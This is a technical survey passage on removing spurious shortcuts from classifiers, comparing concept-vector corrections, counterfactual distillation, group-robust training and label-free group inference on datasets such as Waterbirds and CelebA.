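A shortcut that does not occupy its own region of the image may still correspond to a direction in the network's activations. Let a(x) be the list of activations of some intermediate layer for image x. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in the space of these activations that represents a concept, such as "water background". To find it, researchers collect images with and without the concept, run both sets through the network, and look for the direction that separates the two sets of activations.

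*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its weights as the CAV. But the direction that best separates two sets can differ from the direction that leads from one to the other. Suppose water raises activation 1 and doesn't affect activation 2, and both share the same random noise. Adding water moves an image in the direction (1, 0). The best way to detect water, however, is to subtract activation 2 from activation 1, which cancels the noise, so the classifier's weights point towards (1, −1).

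Dreyer and colleagues recommend a version based on correlation instead. With t = 1 for images that contain the concept and t = 0 for the rest, and bars for averages over all n images, it is

$$h = \sum_{x} \big(a(x) - \bar{a}\big)\,(t - \bar{t}) = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n}\,\big(\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0\big)$$

The right-hand side follows because t takes only two values. Here $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the mean activations of the $n_1$ images with the concept and the $n_0$ images without it, so this CAV is the vector from one mean to the other. To check its accuracy, Dreyer and colleagues inserted artifacts into images and measured how the activations changed. In one network, the correlation-based CAV had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for CAVs from linear classifiers and other regression methods.

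Delzer and Bender point out that all the images used to fit a CAV should usually come from one class. Waterbirds shows why, since its water images show waterbirds far more often than its land images do (85% against 1.6%). If the bird and the background each add their own component to the activations, the difference between the two means is

$$\bar{a}_{\text{water}} - \bar{a}_{\text{land}} = (\text{background direction}) + 0.84 \times (\text{bird direction})$$

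A correction based on this vector would suppress the bird almost as strongly as the background. If the comparison uses only landbirds, the bird component cancels because the kind of bird is the same on both sides. But the comparison then relies on the 184 landbirds on water or, if it uses only waterbirds, on the 56 on land. Fitting a CAV this way therefore requires minority examples that have been identified as such.

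### Projecting the concept out

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, uses the CAV to make every image look the same to the later layers as far as the unwanted concept is concerned. With v for the CAV scaled to length 1 and z for the mean activation of images without the concept, it replaces the activations a with

$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot a - v \cdot z\big)\, v$$

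The term in brackets measures how far the image lies from the reference point z along the concept direction v, and the formula moves the image back by that amount. The image's components at right angles to v stay the same. P-ClArC inserts this step as an extra layer and can leave all existing parameters unchanged.

In the two-feature model, v is (0, 1), and the projection replaces $x_2$ with a constant $z_2$, so the score becomes $0.17 x_1 + 0.67 z_2$. The model no longer responds to the spurious feature, but the constant still shifts every score. If $x_2 = -1$ stands for a land background and land counts as the absence of the concept, then $z_2 = -1$, and a typical waterbird with $x_1 = 1$ gets a score of −0.50. In effect, the projection gives every bird a land background, and a model that relies on the background then classifies them all as landbirds.

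The original design avoids this because it assumes an artifact that appears in only one class, such as a watermark on some horse pictures. An image without a watermark could then belong to any class, so the model already has to classify it by other means. If both values of the spurious attribute predict a class, the reference point could lie between them ($z_2 = 0$ in the example), or the model could be trained further after the projection is added. Delzer and Bender note that this training should change only the layers after the projection. If the earlier layers change too, the network can encode the background in a new direction that the projection doesn't affect.

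P-ClArC also assumes that the concept direction is perpendicular to everything the model should keep, which Anders and colleagues call a "strong assumption". The contaminated Waterbirds vector violates it. If the bird and background directions are perpendicular and equally long, projecting out that vector removes 41% of the bird signal and leaves 41% of the background signal. Even a perfectly fitted CAV can do similar damage if the network encodes the two features in overlapping directions.

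In one of Dreyer and colleagues' experiments on photographs of skin lesions, P-ClArC reduced a network's accuracy on images without the artifact from 84.2% to 19.7%. Overlapping directions are a likely cause, though a badly placed reference point could also have contributed. The loss depends on the network and the layer, and it was less than one percentage point for some other combinations in the same study.

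### Penalizing sensitivity to the concept

Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and trains the later layers to stop responding to the concept. Let $\tilde{f}$ be the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that $\tilde{f}(a(x))$ is the output for image x. The method fine-tunes the network with an added loss for each image:

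$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

The gradient describes how the output responds to each activation, and its dot product with the CAV h gives the output's response to a small step in the concept direction. Penalizing the square of this response works like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but with one direction in activation space in place of a set of pixels. In the two-feature model with h = (0, 1), the penalty is again $w_2^2$.

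RR-ClArC needs no mask, so it can handle a shortcut that is spread over the whole image. On the brightened X-rays, it raised accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7% for the network on which the gradient penalty had no effect. All layers up to the one with the CAV stay frozen during fine-tuning, because updating them could change the concept's direction. Training with RR-ClArC took about 20% longer than usual on this network architecture, compared with 73% longer for the gradient penalty.

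Unlike the projection in P-ClArC, RR-ClArC can be applied to selected classes. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, in a dataset that also has a class for digital clocks, where glowing digits are a useful feature. P-ClArC suppressed the digits for both classes, which lowered accuracy on clocks and similar classes, whereas RR-ClArC could penalize only the tench score's dependence on them.

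To correct all classes at once, the method combines their scores into one number before taking the gradient. Simply adding the scores would hide the effect of a concept that raises one class's score and lowers another's by the same amount. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by giving each class score a random sign for every image.

Like the projection, the penalty depends on a good direction. If the CAV overlaps with the core feature, a strong penalty makes the model less sensitive to that feature too. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on images with the artifact rose with the penalty weight λ up to a point and then fell. A weaker penalty can keep part of the overlapping signal, while the projection removes the whole component along the CAV.

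### Setting a concept's weight to zero

Feedback becomes much simpler if the model already makes its predictions from concepts with names. A *concept bottleneck model* first computes a score for each of a fixed list of concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "water", and then classifies the image from those scores alone. With $c_j(x)$ for the score of concept j and $w_{kj}$ for its weight in class k, the model's score for the class is

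$$s_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j(x) + b_k$$

Someone who sees a large weight from "water" to "waterbird" can set it to zero without a mask or further training. This single edit applies to every image and can leave the concept's weights for other classes unchanged.

Most networks have no concept bottleneck layer. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) adds one to a trained network. The method computes a score for each concept by projecting the network's features onto that concept's activation vector (CAV), then fits a sparse linear classifier to the scores.

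The edit removes the shortcut only if none of the remaining concept scores depend on the background. Suppose the list of concepts contains both "water" and "waves", with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 for the waterbird class. After the weight for "water" is set to zero, the background still influences the prediction through "waves". The same can happen even if no other concept on the list has a name related to water. If the direction for "grey feathers" overlaps with the direction for "water", the "grey feathers" score rises on water backgrounds, and the edited model can still use it. Refitting the remaining weights on the original data would make the problem worse, because the classifier would shift weight to the scores that still vary with the background.

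A concept list may also lack concepts that the classification needs, so deleting "water" can leave too little to classify the bird. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a variant that makes up for missing concepts with a second predictor, which works directly from the network's original features. That predictor can also pick up the background, and editing the concept weights doesn't correct this.

### Adding counterfactual images

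Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) takes the feedback out of the model and puts it into the training data. A *counterfactual* here is an altered copy of an image that differs from the original just enough to change the model's answer. What had to change shows what the model was relying on. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method with a human expert as the source of feedback. One round has four steps:

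1. A generator alters each training image until the model assigns it to a different class.
2. A teacher looks at the altered image and decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual is false, and the image joins the training data with its original class label.
4. The model continues training on the enlarged dataset, or a new model trains on it from the start.

When the generator replaces the lake behind a gull with a forest, a model that relies on the background changes its prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird". The teacher sees the same gull and labels the new image "waterbird". This adds a waterbird on land to the dataset, which is the kind of image it lacked. The teacher does not have to name the shortcut, mark pixels or know which group the original image belonged to.

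If the generator were perfect and the model used only the background, Waterbirds would yield 4,555 false counterfactuals, one for each majority image. Of these, 3,498 would show landbirds on water and 1,057 would show waterbirds on land. With them added to the training set, waterbirds would make up 22% of the images with water and 24% of those with land, so the background would be almost useless for predicting the class. Balancing aims for the same result, but this method adds new images and can be used even when the minority groups are empty. According to Delzer and Bender, the 2023 paper corrected models even when the spurious attribute and the class always agreed in training.

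Accounts of the method differ on how it treats *true* counterfactuals, in which the class really changes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds them to the data under their new label. In Delzer and Bender's description, CFKD discards them because they tend to fall into groups that are already large. A model that relies on the background rarely changes its prediction while the background stays the same, so a true counterfactual that turns a waterbird on water into a landbird will usually change the background to land as well.

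The share of true counterfactuals, called *feedback accuracy*, also measures progress. It approaches 1 as the model's decisions increasingly agree with the teacher's. The measure is useful because CFKD has no group labels for computing worst-group accuracy.

This method needs a good generator. Networks often change their answer in response to faint noise invisible to people, and a generator that adds such noise produces an image that looks identical to the original. The teacher will correctly give it the old label, but adding it to the dataset does not help separate the bird from the background. To avoid this, the generator Delzer and Bender used passes its changes through a diffusion model, an image generator that keeps the result close to realistic pictures, and follows a smoothed copy of the classifier. It also tries to change one feature at a time, because an image with both a new bird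 and a new background counts as a true counterfactual and conceals the shortcut. The number of possible changes from one class to another grows quickly with the number of classes, and so does the work of generating and judging them.

The teacher has to recognise the core feature. Large experiments often use an unbiased model as the teacher, which makes the results easier to reproduce, but in practice someone who had such a model would have little need to correct another one. The 2023 paper's example of ovarian follicles in tissue images suits a human teacher, because an expert can see whether a follicle is there. A BRAF mutation is harder to judge, because confirming it requires a molecular test, and an artificially altered slide image has no corresponding tumour to test.

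## Which labels each method needs, and whether explanations can supply them

All the corrections described so far need a class label for every training image. The table lists what else each one needs, and whether it can remove a shortcut when a minority group has no images.

| Method | Group or attribute labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Other human input | Works when a group is empty |
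|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every image | To choose settings | None | No |
| Balancing | Every image | To choose settings | None | No |
| JTT | None | To choose settings | None | No |
| AFR | None | To choose settings | None | No |
| DFR | None | To retrain the last layer and choose settings | None | No |
| Mask penalties | None | Optional | Masks for some images | Yes |
| P-ClArC | A representative subset | Optional, to choose the layer | None | Only if one class has images with and without the concept |
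| RR-ClArC | A representative subset | Optional, to choose the layer and penalty | None | Only if one class has images with and without the concept |
| Concept editing | None | Optional | Example images of each concept, and a decision about which concept to delete | Yes, if the example images come from elsewhere |
| CFKD | None | None | A verdict on each altered image | Yes |

The two ClArC methods should fit the concept activation vector within a single class, so they need a class in which some images contain the artifact and others do not. Horse pictures meet this condition if only some of them have a watermark, even if no cow pictures have one. The vector cannot be fitted this way if every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, because neither class includes both backgrounds.

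### Group labels in the validation set

JTT and AFR train without group labels, but their published results rely on group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) therefore counts both methods as semi-supervised.

*ExMap* reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% with validation group labels and 62.5% without them. On CelebA, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%. JTT is meant to improve on ordinary ERM, but without the labels it did no better than ERM, which scored 76.8% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The paper lists identical average accuracies for JTT with and without the labels, which suggests that at least the averages don't come from separate runs.

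A large drop is still plausible. Only 182 of CelebA's 19,867 validation images show blond men, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses just 0.9 points of average validation accuracy. Choosing settings by that average therefore does little to favor models that are accurate on the worst group.

Labelling only part of the validation set saves work but makes the choice of settings less reliable. Yang, Liu and colleagues report in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* that when only 5% of the validation images have group labels, AFR's worst-group accuracy falls from 90.4% to 86.6% on Waterbirds and from 82.0% to 77.5% on CelebA. The spread between runs on Waterbirds grows from 1.1 to 4.7 points. Five percent of CelebA's validation set contains about nine blond men, so classifying one more of them correctly or incorrectly changes the group's measured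 accuracy by about 11 points.

### Attribute labels and group labels

Before P-ClArC or RR-ClArC can correct a Waterbirds model, someone has to label which images have a water background. Group DRO needs the same label, because each group is a combination of class and background, and the class labels are already available.

Delzer and Bender note that the ClArC methods need these labels for only a representative subset of the images. They can therefore require fewer labels than group DRO, but their labels contain no additional information. If RR-ClArC beats group DRO when both have labels for the same images, the cause must be how the two methods use the labels.

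Group DRO and RR-ClArC use the labels differently. Group DRO reweights the images and relies on training to find features that work in every group. RR-ClArC assumes that water corresponds to one direction at a certain layer, the same for landbirds and waterbirds. If so, the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds are enough to find that direction, and the penalty then also applies to waterbirds. Group DRO has to learn about waterbirds on land from only 56 images. If RR-ClArC's assumption is wrong, it penalizes the wrong direction.

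Masks are a different kind of input, since a mask over the background doesn't record whether it shows water or land.

### Last-layer retraining with fewer labels

DFR uses group labels to balance the held-out images and to choose its settings. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* tests how much of this labelling is necessary. The simplest variant samples held-out images so that the classes, rather than the groups, are equally common, then retrains the last layer with fixed settings, so it needs no group labels.

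Selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF) compares the predictions of the ERM model and an early-stopped model on held-out images and keeps the images on which they disagree, which come disproportionately from the worst group. This step needs no labels, whereas selecting images by error would require the correct class of every held-out image. A person then labels the class of only the selected images, sometimes as few as 20, and SELF fine-tunes the existing last layer on them.

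The table compares worst-group accuracies. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic group, such as a religion.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
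| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | To choose settings | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | To retrain and choose settings | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds results are less impressive than they look because the people who built the validation set used group labels. Each class in that set is half on land and half on water, so balancing the classes also balances the backgrounds, and retraining the layer requires no further group labels.

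CelebA's validation set is about as skewed as its training set. Balancing the classes raises the share of blond men in the sampled images from 0.9% to 3%, while balancing the groups would raise it to 25%. Class balancing alone scores 13 points lower than DFR on this dataset, and SELF recovers 10 of those points.

SELF still uses group labels to choose its settings, but the paper found that 1% of the usual number of labels was enough. On CelebA, that is about 100 images, probably including only one blond man. So few images give a very poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. Since tuning on them still worked, SELF probably isn't very sensitive to its settings.

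Retraining the last layer can help even without extra data. In one study, researchers split the training set in two, trained a network on one part and retrained its last layer on class-balanced samples from the other. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than with class-balanced ERM on the whole training set. They call this result unexplained, since both parts have the same group imbalance.

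### Suppressing features without group labels

NeuronTune doesn't use group labels for either training or validation. It looks for features in the network's last hidden layer that are more active when the model is wrong. For feature i and class y, it computes

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}\big(\text{activation on misclassified images of class } y\big) - \text{median}\big(\text{activation on correctly classified images of class } y\big)$$

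If the difference is positive, NeuronTune sets the feature to zero and retrains the last layer without it.

Suppose one feature responds to forest. A model that relies on the background misclassifies many waterbirds that have forest behind them, so the feature is strongly active on misclassified waterbirds and weakly active on correctly classified ones. NeuronTune removes the feature because the first activation minus the second is positive. A feature that responds to webbed feet would tend to be less active on the misclassified waterbirds, because the model is more likely to misclassify waterbirds whose feet are hidden.

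Zheng and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that this procedure brings the weights closer to those of an unbiased model. The proof assumes that each feature mixes core and spurious information roughly equally. Under that assumption, the weight on the spurious part does not change, and the improvement comes entirely from a better weight on the core part. A model could therefore become more accurate on minority groups without relying any less on the background.

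Like JTT, the method depends on the model's errors. If a shortcut never fails in the available data, it causes no errors that could reveal the features behind it.

Zheng and colleagues also object that group labels describe a correlation in the data, but the model may have learned a different one. Background labels, for example, are no help if the model relies on the colour cast of the photograph. Explanations are one way to find out what the model relies on, and several methods use them to produce the group labels.

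### Clustering heatmaps

ExMap keeps the group-based training and infers the labels. If a model relies on different cues for different images, its heatmaps should form clusters, and the clusters may correspond to values of the spurious attribute. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ERM model and run it on the validation images.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image.
3. Cluster all the heatmaps together, without regard to class.
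4. Treat each combination of class and cluster as a group.
5. Retrain the model with DFR, JTT or another method that takes group labels.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the network. With $z_{jk}$ for the contribution of unit j to unit k in the next layer, the relevance of unit j is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

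Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the scores of the pixels add up to the output score.

The clustering step follows spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), an older technique in which a person inspects the clusters and decides what they mean. In Delzer and Bender's tests, SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and very small minority groups.

*ExMap* compares three sources of group labels for DFR. GEORGE, an earlier method, clusters the network's internal features instead of heatmaps. In the coloured-digits dataset, the task is to decide whether a digit is above 4, and colour is the spurious attribute. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify a car as urban or country, and the shortcut can be either the background or a nearby object. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

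| Dataset | ERM | DFR, feature clusters (GEORGE) | DFR, heatmap clusters (ExMap) | DFR, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, nearby object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

On Waterbirds, ExMap performs as well as methods that use the true group labels, but so does class-balanced last-layer retraining, which doesn't use clusters. CelebA is a better test of whether the clusters help. ExMap reaches 84.4% there, well above the 73.7% achieved by class balancing, although the two papers implement the retraining differently. On UrbanCars, methods that use the true group labels still score five or six points higher than ExMap.

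Most of the gain is available without an explanation method, since clustering features comes within 0.8 to 2.3 points of clustering heatmaps on every dataset. On Waterbirds, JTT performs similarly with ExMap's groups (86.9%) and with true validation labels (86.7%). The paper also reuses hyperparameters chosen with group labels in earlier papers, so true labels may have influenced the results indirectly.

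Results on test images that show only the bird are more favourable to heatmaps. The model retrained with ExMap's groups was 78.5% accurate on these images, compared with 73.2% for GEORGE's groups and 64.7% for the true labels. This suggests that the clusters are more than an imperfect copy of the true labels.

Clusters can also help when there are several shortcuts and the annotator knows only one of them. On UrbanCars with both shortcuts present, an unusual background lowered the ERM model's accuracy by 8.2 points and an unusual object lowered it by 14.2. DFR with background labels reduced the background drop to 0.3 points but increased the object drop to 29.2. DFR with object labels had the opposite effect. ExMap's clusters reduced both drops, to 5.9 points for background and 9.9 for object. DFR with labels for both attributes reduced them further, to 4.6 and 5.4, but someone must know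 about both shortcuts beforehand.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, compare ExMap with several methods that use group labels. They took ExMap's Waterbirds and CelebA figures from the original ExMap paper but ran it themselves on two other datasets. In the first, a model sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and eights are rare in training. Worst-group accuracy was 93.9% for ERM, 96.7% for ExMap, 96.8% for group DRO and 97.1% for DFR. The second contains skin lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. ERM, ExMap and DFR performed almost identically on it, even on images without patches, so it is of little use for comparing them.

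Garg and colleagues also propose a method that uses errors instead of heatmaps. It sends correctly classified images to an "easy" branch of the network and misclassified images to a "hard" branch, and both branches remain part of the final model. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. ExMap is 4.5 points better on Waterbirds and 1.7 points worse on CelebA, so these results give no clear reason to prefer explanations to errors as a source of groups.

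Their analysis gives a formula for how well errors should identify minority images. Let ρ be the share of images whose attribute matches their class, and let ε be the probability that the first model's prediction departs from the attribute. Then

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%. The actual figure for JTT's error set was about 46%, because the formula assumes the same ε for both classes, and JTT's first model had a different ε for each.

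### Comparing images with example pictures

Concept DRO, by Yang and colleagues, gets its labels from images unrelated to the task. For Waterbirds, they used an image generator to make 50 land scenes and 50 water scenes, without group labels, and used the two sets to fit a concept activation vector in the features of an ERM model. They scored each training and validation image by the cosine similarity between its features and this vector, then fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores to split the images into "land" and "water". Group DRO used these labels for training and model selection.

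The worst-group accuracies were close to those of group DRO with true labels:

| Dataset | Concept DRO | Group DRO, true labels | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 89.9% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | 88.0% | 88.9% | 47.7% |
| Coloured digits, five classes | 69.3% | 74.7% | 0.0% |

The labels worked surprisingly well, given that they contained many errors. On Waterbirds, on average, 76.3% of the images in an inferred group belonged there (precision), and 83.9% of a group's images ended up in the right group (recall).

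Even a small error rate can do a lot of damage when the groups differ greatly in size. If a random 10% of the background labels in Waterbirds were wrong, the inferred group of waterbirds on land would contain about 50 correctly labelled images and 106 images of waterbirds on water. After balancing the inferred groups, a rule that used only the background would still be right on 84% of the weighted data, compared with 50% if the labels were correct.

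Concept DRO's errors are probably not random, which may explain why it did better than this calculation suggests. The scores come from the ERM model's features, so a forest scene labeled "water" is likely to be one that the model also treats as water. The wrong label may then be more useful than the correct one for breaking the model's shortcut.

The example pictures have to resemble the data, though. Yang and colleagues knew that the land scenes in Waterbirds show bamboo or broadleaf trees, so they prompted the image generator for those. With less specific prompts, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.1%, and with the most general ones it fell to 53.1%, below ERM. Accuracy fell less on CelebA, from 87.9% with pictures of celebrity faces to 75.6% with pictures of men and women in general.

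The relevance of the pictures mattered more than their number. Concept DRO beat GEORGE on both datasets with only four pictures in total, and with 40 it came close to methods that use validation group labels. But someone without true group labels can't easily tell good pictures from bad ones, because Concept DRO also uses the inferred labels to choose its final model.

### Looking for unstable concepts

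Concept DRO requires a person to name the spurious attribute. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISC, which selects the attribute from a bank of 224 concepts, each represented by 200 generated pictures. DISC assumes that a core feature, such as the shape of a cat, is useful in any part of the data, while a spurious one, such as a bed, is more useful in some parts than in others.

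DISC first clusters the images of each class by an ERM model's features and predictions, then combines clusters from different classes into several subsets of the data. For each subset j, it computes the gradient $M_j$ of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The gradient's component along the activation vector $v_i$ of concept i measures how training on that subset would change the model's use of the concept. The variance of this component across subsets is the concept's sensitivity:

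$$S_i = \text{Var}_j\big( (v_i \cdot M_j^{\top})_{y} \big)$$

The subscript y selects the class most strongly associated with the concept. A high value means the concept is probably spurious. DISC then blends pictures of the concept into images of the other classes, for example beds into photographs of dogs, and keeps the original class labels. It repeats the calculation in every epoch because the model may switch to another shortcut during training.

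The concept bank doesn't have to contain the exact attribute. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from it, DISC selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. On skin lesion photographs, where rulers were one of the shortcuts, "stripes" was among the most sensitive concepts.

On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with different typical surroundings, DISC had a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 66.0% for group DRO and 64.6% for JTT. DISC also beat group DRO on satellite images from different regions, by 36.1% to 30.8%, although ERM with ordinary data augmentation reached 35.7%.

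On Waterbirds, the order was reversed, with 88.7% for DISC and 90.6% for group DRO. Wu and colleagues also used group labels there, giving the minority groups extra weight to stabilize DISC's training. Extra weight alone produced 76.2%, so the blended pictures probably account for much of the improvement. None of these comparisons shows what the same blending would achieve with true attribute labels, because group DRO is a different training method.

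DISC's largest gain was on the skin lesions, where it scored an AUROC of 55.1%, against 36.4% for both ERM and group DRO. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing scores 50%. The correction stopped the shortcuts from pushing the model's score below chance, but the result is barely better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DISC needs some counterexamples. If every cat in the training set is on a bed, nothing in the data distinguishes the cat from the bed, and the usefulness of the two features varies together.

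### Readable rules for text

In text, a rule that a computer can run may replace the heatmap or the concept vector. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. A pattern had to pass three checks before it could define groups:

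1. It is associated with a class in one part of the training data, and the association also holds in another part.
2. The classifier predicts that class more often when the pattern is present, even among examples that belong to a different class.
3. The classifier's confidence in that class falls when a language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer.

UNMASK uses each remaining pattern to divide the data into groups by class and by whether the pattern is present. It then samples equally from these groups and passes the sample to DFR.

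On CivilComments, UNMASK found ten rules. Six contained words for demographic groups and together covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled, all except male and female. Others involved patterns that the annotators hadn't labelled, such as insults and frequent use of "you". DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% with groups based on these rules and 64.8% with groups based on the ten most predictive single words, compared with 59.0% for ERM.

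Ravuru and Srivastava say this matches DFR with hand-labelled groups, for which they cite 70.1% from earlier work. However, their own figure is the lowest accuracy over 16 combinations of class and identity. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports that the original DFR work used a version of the dataset with only four groups, and its own run of DFR on that version scored 81.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava's figure and the 70.1% may therefore measure different things. A fair test would run the same training with both sets of labels.

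The checks are also relevant to the objection that group labels may describe a correlation the model hasn't learned. In MultiNLI, one pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction are ten times higher when this pattern is present, but Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers and found that neither relied on it. They also tried the checks on film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because they help make a review positive. The third check rejected every such pattern it tested.

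Rejecting patterns that the model doesn't use had little effect on the correction. On CivilComments, one of the ten rules failed a stricter version of the third check for one classifier. Leaving that rule out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs.

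## When the two kinds of feedback are equivalent in theory

Group balancing and an explanation penalty are equivalent if they lead to the same classifier. The two-feature linear model used earlier to illustrate attribution penalties is simple enough to show when this happens. Here the spurious feature agrees with the label in only a share ρ of examples, rather than in all of them as before, so there are minority groups to weight.

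### Separate core and spurious features

Let the label y and the spurious attribute a each be +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature $x_1$ is y plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature $x_2$ is a plus noise of variance 0.25. The correlation between label and attribute is $c = 2\rho - 1$. With unlimited data, squared error and a penalty of $\lambda w_2^2$, the best weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{1.25 + \lambda - c^2}{2.5 + 2\lambda - c^2}, \qquad\qquad w_2 = \frac{c}{2.5 + 2\lambda - c^2}$$

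Balancing the groups sets c to 0, which makes the numerator of $w_2$ zero. With an ideal penalty, λ grows without limit, and so does the denominator of $w_2$. Both methods lead to $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0$. In the table, the initial training set has label and attribute agreeing 95% of the time.

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Accuracy, majority groups | Accuracy, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
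| ERM | 0.26 | 0.53 | 98.3% | 23.2% |
| Minority weighted up to 20% of the data | 0.42 | 0.28 | 94.4% | 62.1% |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Balanced groups | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Penalty with λ → ∞ | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The two corrections also match at intermediate strengths. For example, a penalty with λ = 10 gives the same decision boundary as weighting the minority groups up to about 45% of the data. Group DRO reaches the same solution as balancing, (0.5, 0). All four groups have the same loss there, and any other weights raise the average of the group losses and therefore the largest one.

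*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, balancing groups by reweighting images gives the same model as balancing them by discarding images, because the weight on a group cancels the group's share of the data. The paper also shows that errors in the attribute labels hurt both methods equally. As the error rate approaches 50%, worst-group accuracy falls to that of plain ERM. A mask penalty doesn't use attribute labels, so these errors don't affect it.

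### Groups too small to weight

If the minority groups are empty, c stays at 1 under any weighting, but the penalty still drives $w_2$ to zero.

Groups that are tiny but not empty cause trouble for a different reason, which the formulas above don't show because they assume unlimited data. In studying overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues add N noise features to a model with one core and one spurious feature. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can then memorize an example, meaning that it uses that example's noise to predict it correctly without affecting its other predictions.

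Such a model can fit every training example, so group weights no longer affect where unregularized logistic regression ends up. It converges to the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest squared weights among all those that fit the data with a margin of at least 1, and every memorized example adds to that sum. Sagawa and colleagues compare the cost of two strategies, with $n_{\min}$ for the number of minority examples, n for all examples, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise columns taken together, and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ for positive constants:

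$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \ge \gamma_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

The penalty for using the spurious feature therefore grows only with the size of the minority groups, while the penalty for using the core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. With noise of variance 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in 16% of examples, so by a rough count the shortcut carries the smaller penalty whenever the minority groups make up less than 16% of the data.

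They prove that with enough noise columns, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. Without noise columns, a reweighted model's worst-group error stays below 1/4. The proof assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and at least 100 minority examples. Waterbirds is far less imbalanced, so the theorem shows only that the failure can happen.

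The evidence that this happens at milder imbalances is experimental. Sagawa and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CelebA with group weights and varied its width. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower. Training a wide network on a balanced subsample instead lowered its worst-group error to 15.1%, because subsampling removes majority examples that a model using the core feature would otherwise have to memorize.

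If the mask penalty holds the spurious weight at zero in the noise-column model, the core feature is the only feature left that generalizes. The model still memorizes the training examples that the core feature misclassifies, but this hardly affects its predictions on new examples. With core noise of variance 1, the test error is about 16% in every group, even if the training set has no minority examples.

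Large models can still do well on minority groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) that under ERM a larger model never hurt worst-group accuracy, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a regression model with two groups. Neither result conflicts with the argument about weights, since ERM doesn't use any.

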